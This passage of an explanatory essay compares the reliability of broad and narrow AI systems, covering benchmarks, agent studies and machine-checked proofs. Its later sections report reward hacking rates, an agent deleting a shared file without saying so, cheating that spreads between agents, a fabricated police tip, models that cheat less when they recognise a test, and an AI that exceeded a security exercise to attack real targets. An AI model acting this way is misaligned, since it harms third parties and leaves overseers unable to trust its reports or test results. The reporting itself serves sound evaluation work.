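This makes the two companies' crash rates hard to compare. Suppose Tesla's software made a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and drivers corrected all but one in 1,000 of them. The cars would crash once in a million miles, but that figure would be a poor guide to how the software would perform alone. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and may use it mainly on easy roads.

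Tesla's taxi service might allow a fairer comparison, but eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reported in late 2025 that the service still used human drivers. A proper test would need many driverless miles from both companies on the same kinds of road, with the same definition of a crash. Until then, Waymo's better-documented record can't show that its smaller domain makes its technology more reliable than Tesla's.

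### Broad training for a limited job

A system with a small operating domain can still be trained broadly. In December 2025 Waymo described a foundation model that supports its driving system. One component, which the company trained using Google's general model Gemini, helps the cars interpret rare and complicated scenes. Like Drexler's translator, the product uses broad knowledge for a single task, and its domain is still restricted.

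Broad training might help with events that can happen even on mapped roads, such as an unusual arrangement of cones or a police officer's hand signals, but the evidence so far doesn't show how much. Waymo's second recall in November 2026 concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to. Its published crash rates combine all versions of the software, so they don't show the foundation model's separate effect.

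## Language models against specialist models on the same task

Researchers can test the effect of breadth on reliability more directly with language models than with driverless cars, because they can give a broad model and a narrow one the same questions and count each one's wrong answers.

Developers first train a language model on a single task, predicting the next piece of a text. Doing this well across much of the web takes many skills. A model needs some French to continue "The French for 'bread' is" and some knowledge of code to continue a half-finished program. Developers then train the model on examples of requests with good responses, so that it carries out an instruction instead of continuing the text. Users can then choose a task by typing an instruction.

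RealKM's *The benefits of narrow AI, and the challenges in its creation* points out that developers usually make a specialist by training a general model further on one task. A specialist made this way keeps much of the general model's breadth. Developers train some specialists from scratch instead, and those never had that breadth.

### Science: one model on both sides

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science specialists 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%. Some Claude models declined certain questions about viruses, and these refusals counted as wrong answers, so the general models' average may slightly understate their ability.

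All four specialists belong to the Intern series, so the result may reflect that series more than specialisation. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of specialisation from those of differences in size, training or settings.

One of these specialists, Intern-S1-Pro, is the general model in another comparison. It has a trillion parameters, and Shanghai AI Laboratory trained it on both general and scientific material. In *Intern-S1-Pro*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared it with Biology-Instruction, a specialist in DNA, RNA and protein sequences, on 21 biology tasks. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 and Biology-Instruction averaged 39.2, although Biology-Instruction did better on four tasks.

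Both models had trained on the same biological data, which the researchers had reworded into more fluent text for Intern-S1-Pro. But Intern-S1-Pro was also much larger, so breadth may not explain the gap. Nearly half of the gap comes from two protein tasks. On the other 19 tasks, Intern-S1-Pro led by about 8 points on average. On one of the protein tasks, predicting fluorescence, Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.1 and the specialist scored 2.6, which suggests that the specialist had barely learned the task.

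The same paper gives scores for general models that nobody had adapted to these tasks:

| Model | Biological sequences | Small molecules | Microscope images | Mixed scientific images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52.5 | 74.8 | 63.3 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.0 | 58.3 | 69.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.2 | 48.2 | 60.4 | 47.5 |
| Biology-Instruction | 39.2 | – | – | – |

On biological sequences, even the smaller specialist scored more than three times as high as Gemini 3 Pro. On images, Intern-S1-Pro scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.2 and lower than Gemini 3 Pro. A likely reason is that general training data contain many pictures and charts but few DNA sequences with useful explanations. This would also help explain why general models did better on Han and colleagues' questions, which depend heavily on reading images.

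Zou and colleagues warn that simply mixing scientific records with ordinary text during training can cause learning from one to harm performance on the other. To reduce this interference, they turned tables into sentences, varied the wording of the instructions, and put different fixed instructions before scientific and general training examples. Breadth can therefore cause interference, even if developers can reduce it enough for the broad model to outperform specialist models.

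### Computer use and medicine

*OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models as agents that operate a phone or computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Specialist models took the top eight places overall.

The overall ranking averages the rankings for safety, task performance, robustness and efficiency. Efficiency measures speed and cost, which have little to do with reliability. If we average only the other three, specialists still take the top three places, but two general models, GLM-4.5V and Qwen3-VL-32B, enter the top eight.

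The best specialist, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, completed 25.7% of the tasks. The best general model, Qwen3-VL-32B, completed 16.2%, despite having about four times as many parameters. Comparisons between models of the same size are less one-sided. Among the models with 32 billion parameters, the specialist GUI-owl completed 18.8%, while the general model Qwen3-VL completed 16.2% and its older version, Qwen2.5-VL, completed 8.3%. Among the models with 8 billion parameters, the general Qwen3-VL completed 12.6%, more than one of the specialists, MAI-UI, which completed 7.2%.

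Developers made these specialists by adapting general models to computer use, so the results support giving a general model extra training on the task rather than building a narrow model from the start. Wu and colleagues suggest that adaptation helps partly by removing unneeded general abilities, but they did not test whether the specialists had lost any. They also left out models not designed specifically for this work, such as GPT-5.

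The clinical evidence is mixed too. Physicians in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* preferred a specialised tool to three general models, but the medical models in *CareMedEval dataset* did not consistently outperform the general models they were paired with. The physicians' ratings are probably more useful to a hospital choosing a product, while the paired models are better evidence of whether specialisation itself helps.

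### Adding one task at a time

Models that work with tables of data allow a tighter test of breadth. They might predict one column from the others, fill in missing entries, or generate artificial rows that resemble the real ones. *One Table, Many Queries* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares general models that do all three tasks with sets of specialists, one for each task. It ranks every method on each task and judges each side by its worst ranking.

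Whether general or specialist models generated better artificial data depended on the measure. Two general models, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, beat the specialists by 16 and 14 percentile points on usefulness, such as how well a predictor works after training on the artificial rows. The specialists did better than every general model on fidelity, which includes how closely the artificial rows match the statistics of the real ones. A company that wants data for training a predictor might therefore choose one of those two general models, while a company that needs an accurate statistical copy might choose a specialist.

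These models differed in design as well as breadth, so Wang, Li and colleagues ran a second experiment that varied the tasks. They trained each of five model designs on every combination of the three tasks, from one to all three. The training budget for each design stayed the same, so a model with three tasks was trained less on each.

The three tasks were prediction, generating artificial rows and filling gaps. Including a task in the training improved performance on it more than adding any other task did, but training on one task alone never gave the best results for that task. On average, models trained on all three tasks made the best predictions. Models trained on generation and prediction produced the best artificial rows, and models trained on gap-filling and prediction filled gaps best.

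The experiment covered only five datasets, and the effect of adding another task varied between designs. Training on one task sometimes appeared to help with a different one, but none of these benefits met the researchers' standard for a robust result. If breadth generally hurt performance by a large amount, the experiment should have shown it, because each added task left less training for the others. These results may not extend to chatbots, which perform far more tasks than the three related ones tested here.

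### Did larger models become less reliable?

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, is the best-known evidence that progress in language models reduced reliability. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks that involved rearranging information. They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (giving no real answer).

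Larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, were correct more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and often gave a wrong answer where an earlier model would have given none. They still made errors on easy questions, so users could not find a level of difficulty at which the models were safe to trust.

A model can therefore become more accurate and give more wrong answers at the same time. Suppose an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and avoids 40. A new one answers 60 correctly and 35 incorrectly, and avoids five. The new model gets more questions right, but 63% of the answers it gives are correct, compared with 67% for the old model. Which is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

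Later models make fewer mistakes, but they have not fully solved either problem. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine open models scored between 95% and 97% on an easy task, deciding whether a film review is positive. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels, but users would still need to check the models' answers.

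Models in 2026 also often answered when they lacked the evidence. Han and colleagues repeated their science questions with the images removed. The models pointed out that evidence was missing and withheld a concrete answer in only 9.2% of 31,248 cases. This is a strict test of abstention, because the instructions asked for an answer and the remaining text sometimes contained clues. But removing the images lowered accuracy by 14.5 points on average, so the models often answered without information they needed.

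### The same question in different words

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that a model becomes consistent once it has mastered a task, so its answers no longer depend much on the wording. They tested the nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, giving each example in 24 versions with changes such as rephrasing, random added characters and different temperature settings, which control how random the output is. They counted a model as consistent on an example only if all 24 answers agreed.

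High accuracy alone produces some consistency. If a model is right 96% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, the chance that it is right in all 24 versions is 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. On the film reviews, the models gave the same answer every time for 81% to 94% of examples, so their mistakes must have clustered on particular reviews.

Across all the models and datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Much of that relationship probably reflects differences in difficulty between the datasets, which ranged from film reviews to graduate-level science. Models with similar scores can still differ in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of examples and gpt-oss-20b on 56%.

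The tests also didn't include deliberate attacks. KataGo had mastered Go by ordinary measures but still lost to the ring strategy, so good performance doesn't guarantee robustness to such attacks.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues set a harder test of consistency in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025). They started with 541 instructions that a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. For each one they wrote nine close variants: three with different wording, three with an extra, compatible requirement, and three with a slightly changed task or limit, such as "around 450 words". A model passed only if it met the original type of requirement in all ten versions.

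| Model | Passed the original | Passed all ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 failed only one in 25 instructions by its ordinary score, but it failed at least one of the ten versions of more than a fifth of them. If it had failed versions at random at its ordinary rate, it would have done worse, passing all ten versions of only about 66% of the instructions. Newer and larger models generally did better among the 46 tested, which fits Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' claim. Rankings could change, however, as with Gemma-3-IT-27B, which ranked 17th among the open models on the original instructions but seventh on all ten versions.

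Dong and colleagues also trained a small general model, Qwen2.5-7B, and as they added more near-variants of the same instructions, the share of instructions on which it passed all ten versions rose steadily to above 45%. When they trained it on a general collection of instructions instead, its score fell slightly. Specialised training therefore improved consistency on the kind of task it covered, much as it had improved computer use.

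### More errors towards the end of an answer

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that bigger language models are less reliable. Models from three families wrote long factual answers, and another AI model checked each claim with a web search. Chakrabarti then estimated how often claims were false at the start of an answer and how much that rate rose by the end.

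The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen3 on general topics. Multiplying the starting rate by the rise gives the approximate rate at the end of the answer.

| Parameters | False at the start | Relative rise by the end | False at the end, roughly | Claims supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 37.1% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 59.3% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 75.2% |

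The largest model's error rate rose the most in relative terms, but its claims at the end of an answer were still far more accurate than the smallest model's at the start. In the ordinary sense, the largest model was the most reliable of the three.

The relative rise also exaggerates the effect of size. In a test on biographies, about 97% of the smallest model's claims were false from the start, so its error rate could barely rise, while the largest model's started at about 14% and could rise much further. On the general topics in the table, the error rate of the 4-billion-parameter model rose most in percentage points, by about 23, compared with 17 for the largest model and 9 for the smallest. The increase in percentage points therefore does not grow steadily with size.

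Chakrabarti attributes the decline to earlier mistakes. A language model bases each word on the words before it, including any false claims. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.71 times in the model with 8 billion parameters.

A false claim might also follow another because the topic is hard. To test whether one causes the next, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the one writing the answer. After a false claim appeared, Chakrabarti made the writing model less likely to choose words on which the two models' probabilities differed unusually. This reduced the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The result supports a causal effect, but the method isn't a ready fix, because anyone with the stronger model could use that instead.

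The two results are compatible because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured whether a model's answer stays the same when the wording changes, whereas Chakrabarti measured whether claims stay true through a long answer. The first result is somewhat reassuring for a company that uses a model to sort film reviews. Someone reading a long model-written biography has reason to check the later claims more carefully, and accuracy declining in this way may matter more for agents that work through long tasks.

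Neither study tests breadth directly. The small and large Qwen3 models accept the same range of requests, so differences between them reflect size and any differences in training. A finding that larger models are more accurate therefore doesn't show that broader models are.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

Comparing a general model with a narrower version of itself would test breadth more directly, but the narrow version is difficult to make. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied this problem in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), which RealKM summarises.

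Experiments on an artificial task showed that training a small network from scratch on a single narrow skill is sometimes a poor way to teach it that skill. Some skills depend on simpler ones, which broad data can teach first. If a task requires a network to combine three simpler judgments, and its training examples show only the final answer, the network gets little guidance until it can make all three. Examples of each judgment on its own would let it learn them one at a time. A specialist may therefore need broad training even if nobody will ever use its other skills.

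Developers can instead start with a large general model and transfer the wanted skill to a smaller one. In distillation, they train the small model to imitate the large one. In pruning, they delete parts of the large model while trying to keep those the skill needs. This can be difficult because skills can be spread across a network and share parts. For example, CLIP's spider unit responded both to pictures of spiders and to the written word "spider". Deleting it to stop CLIP from confusing words with objects might also make CLIP worse at recognising spiders.

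Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that pruning produced better small, narrow models than distillation or training from scratch. Their pruning method was simple, and they think a more sophisticated one might separate skills better. Their results concern how well the narrow models keep the wanted skill, so they don't show that these models fail less often than the original general model.

RealKM suggests that narrow systems may have properties that are easier to verify. Whether this is true of a pruned model depends partly on whether pruning removed the unwanted skills. If they remain in parts of the model that the wanted skill also uses, a tester still has to look for them, even though the developer offers the model for only one task.

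## General agents: capability has risen faster than consistency

An agent uses a language model to carry out a whole job, such as changing a flight or repairing a program. It may take hundreds of steps before a person looks at the result, whereas a chatbot waits for a new message after each answer. General agents are the broadest AI systems so far. A single agent can browse the web, edit files, run programs and send messages, and it has to handle whatever it finds.

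### How mistakes add up

An agent works in a loop. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to Friday. A controlling program, called a scaffold, gives the model the request and a list of tools, such as one that looks up bookings. The model writes a command that uses a tool. The scaffold runs the command in the environment, here the airline's database, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next command, and the loop continues until the model signals that the job is finished.

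Each step in an agent's task builds on the earlier ones, so a single mistake can spoil the job. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 90% chance, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, but agents often can. A faulty program usually produces an error message, which the agent can read before trying again. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of completing the 100 steps rises to about 61%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to about 90%.

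However, an agent can't repair a mistake it doesn't notice or can't undo. The airline's database will accept a booking for the wrong Friday without an error message, and nobody can take back an email the recipient has already read. One mistake may also lead to another, as Chakrabarti found with false claims in long answers.

### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested how dependable 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, are as agents. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes records in a database, for example to issue a refund. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers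 in the marking key, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words where they could, but the runs still differed. Rounding can cause this, because the order of calculations affects how the results are rounded, and on a shared server that order can depend on how many other people are using it.

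The researchers used twelve measures, in four groups:

| Group | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the runs had the same outcome, used the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same | Outcomes and costs varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remained when tools failed, data formats changed or someone reworded the instructions | Most models coped with failures and new formats; rewording hurt some much more than others |
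| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success rate and was higher for its successes than for its failures | The match improved; telling successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents broke the rules, and how serious the violations were | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

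Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months the study covers, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues reported safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The robustness result is an encouraging sign that agents can recover from errors. The researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and most agents did nearly as well as before. But a failed tool usually returns an error message, so the test doesn't show how often agents notice their own mistakes without one.

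### Once in five attempts, or all five

Developers can describe the same agent as very capable or very unreliable, depending on how they count repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Its chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. For five attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success | Five successes |
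|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.0% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95.1% |

The two counts are equal if an agent completes the same tasks every time, so a wide gap means the agent completes many tasks only some of the time. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a website that presents the study's findings, reports a substantial gap for every model.

The first count matters when someone can easily pick out the successful attempt. For example, a programmer can have an agent write five versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. The second count is more useful to an airline, because each customer's refund has to be right the first time.

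### Structured jobs improved more than open-ended ones

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured work may make consistent behaviour easier, while open-ended work offers more ways to fail. They add that other factors, such as task difficulty or how they ran the tests, may also contribute.

The same models did both sets of tasks, so their breadth can't explain the difference. If structure does explain it, a company could make a general model more dependable by giving it a limited job, much as Waymo limits where its cars drive. But the evidence is thin, because the τ-bench results rest on 26 tasks and each set of tasks used a different scaffold. Some agents also showed the opposite pattern and were more reliable on open-ended tasks than on customer service. A better test would give agents the same jobs with and without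 a fixed procedure.

### Larger models were less consistent but safer

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

The formula for outcome consistency may explain part of the result. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs of a task scores (2p − 1)² on that task. It scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds in half of them. A small model that never completes a hard task therefore scores higher than a large model that completes it half the time, even though most users would prefer the large one.

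Better calibration, meaning a closer match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, also doesn't necessarily help users decide which results to check. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't distinguish its successes from its failures. To be useful for this, its confidence has to be higher when it succeeds than when it fails, and on GAIA some of the most recent models had become worse at making that distinction.

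### How long a job an agent can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures agents' capability by the length of the tasks they complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon as the time at which it predicts an 80% chance.

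GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and first estimated its 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at just over an hour. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the 50% horizon as about 12 hours.

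In half a year, the 50% horizon grew at least fivefold, while the 80% horizon grew about two-and-a-half-fold. Over the longer run, METR has found very similar trends for the two horizons, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them. METR also enlarged its task set between these two measurements, so a single pair of models is only weak evidence that the 50% horizon is growing faster than the 80% horizon.

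The gap between the horizons is also wider than a constant error rate would produce. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5 it was less than a fifth, and for Opus 4.6 about a fourteenth on the first estimates. This is probably because some short tasks are very hard for agents and some long ones are easy. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

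Human time is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but would barely change their rate of growth.

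The newest models are too capable for this measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

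None of this gives the 99% horizon, which would be more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. METR doesn't publish one because estimating it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

An agent can also appear to succeed by cheating. In reward hacking, it exploits a flaw in how its work is checked instead of doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the scoring program. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It gives cheating rates for 20 models across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another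 team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The individual figures are uncertain (the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%). But the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and these are all general models offered for much the same range of work. Breadth can't account for a difference that large, so much of it must depend on how each company trains its models.

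A model that rarely cheats in one set of scenarios may cheat more often in another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of test runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gives the same rate for both. Counts of cheating may also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

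The rate also depends on what other agents do, which testing one agent at a time would miss. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if that cheat had been accepted. Most copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

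### A false tip to the police

An agent can follow its instructions and still do something their author never considered. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

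The model wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields blank, as the form allowed, and submitted the tip. A filter marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators.

The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. A false homicide tip is arguably destructive, but the instructions left that judgement to the model.

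ONCOCIN's rules could have a similar gap, since a condition missing from every rule would not appear in any table. But ONCOCIN could only recommend treatment for a cancer patient, whereas an agent with a web browser can act on almost any page that accepts input. A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the false tip. It would also have stopped the agent from doing harmless tasks, such as searching a library catalogue, and whoever wrote the ban would still have had to think of the next omission.

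### When an agent recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It weakens test results because a model that behaves better when it detects a test will look more reliable than it is in use. A general model has read a great deal about AI testing and may notice that a scenario looks artificial. Narrow systems such as the ACAS Xu networks don't have this problem, because they give the same advice for the same five numbers whether those come from a simulator or a real encounter.

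To test whether this affects behaviour, peralice took a scenario that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, as peralice says, and comes from a single scenario with an unusually obvious hint.

Suppose, though, that an agent cheats in 7% of runs when it detects a test and 34% when it doesn't, and that it detects nine tests in ten. Testers would measure a rate of about 10%, but customers would experience 34%. More test runs would make the testers more confident in the wrong figure, and the 3/p rule would also fail, because the agent cheats less in tests than in real use.

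Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs that awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the test results for it.

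A model can also mistake the real world for a test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access that AISI had deliberately provided. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one of these, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

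Brinsa reports that in Anthropic's replays, the company's newer models began the attack at most 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubted that the newer models did better because they recognized they were being tested. AISI was unsure, because those models mentioned being tested far more often.

Developers can also monitor agents as they work, which avoids relying on artificial tests. They commonly use a second AI model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning, and to stop the agent before it does harm. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

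## Machine-checked proofs: a general system whose output a small program can verify

Testing a general agent is hard partly because the results have to predict how it will behave in situations the tests didn't cover. For some kinds of work, people can check each result instead, so the agent's behavior elsewhere matters much less. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. In 2026, general AI models produced proofs that settled famous open problems, and a system called Lean checked every step.

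### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a language for writing programs, mathematical statements and proofs. Every expression in it has a type, the kind of thing the expression stands for. The type of 5, for instance, is "natural number". As Naskrecki explains in *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Lean checks a proof by confirming that the expression has the type its author gave it.

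Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The part before ":=" is the statement that, for any two statements p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is true. The part after ":=" is the proof. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, with a proof of p first and a proof of q second. The expression swaps the two items of h, which gives a proof of "q and p", so Lean accepts it. Lean would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, because that pair proves "p and q".

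People rarely write long proofs in this form. They use commands called tactics, which search for a proof and build the expression. The software behind these tactics is tens of thousands of lines long and may contain bugs. But Lean passes the finished expression to a much smaller program, the kernel, which checks it against a fixed set of logical rules, so only the kernel has to be correct for the check to be reliable.

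This works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that it equals 83 × 97 with one multiplication, wherever the factors came from. Similarly, an unreliable AI model can submit bad proofs to the kernel, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless there is a fault in the checking. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends its strictest checks for both.

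### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that wherever this function equals zero, apart from the well-understood cases of −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's general AI model.

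Alpöge chose the direction of the proof attempt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him describing how he combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. The argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proved a related hypothesis using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a long chain of operations called theta lifts.

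Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean instead of an ordinary paper. A prose version drafted with Claude had passed 250,000 pages. A referee reading 50 pages a day would need nearly 14 years to read it. Alpöge admitted not having mastered large parts of the argument.

The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, nevertheless certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

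| Question | How the volunteers answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate copy of Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

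Mathematicians elsewhere ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda, one of the independent checkers, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on a large computer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that a full set of checks ran without errors.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, including the hypothesis and a generalised form for a family of related functions. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all accepted it.

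Earlier, in October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a certain logic problem takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a Lean proof. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI had also fully translated into Lean its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow.

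### What people still have to trust

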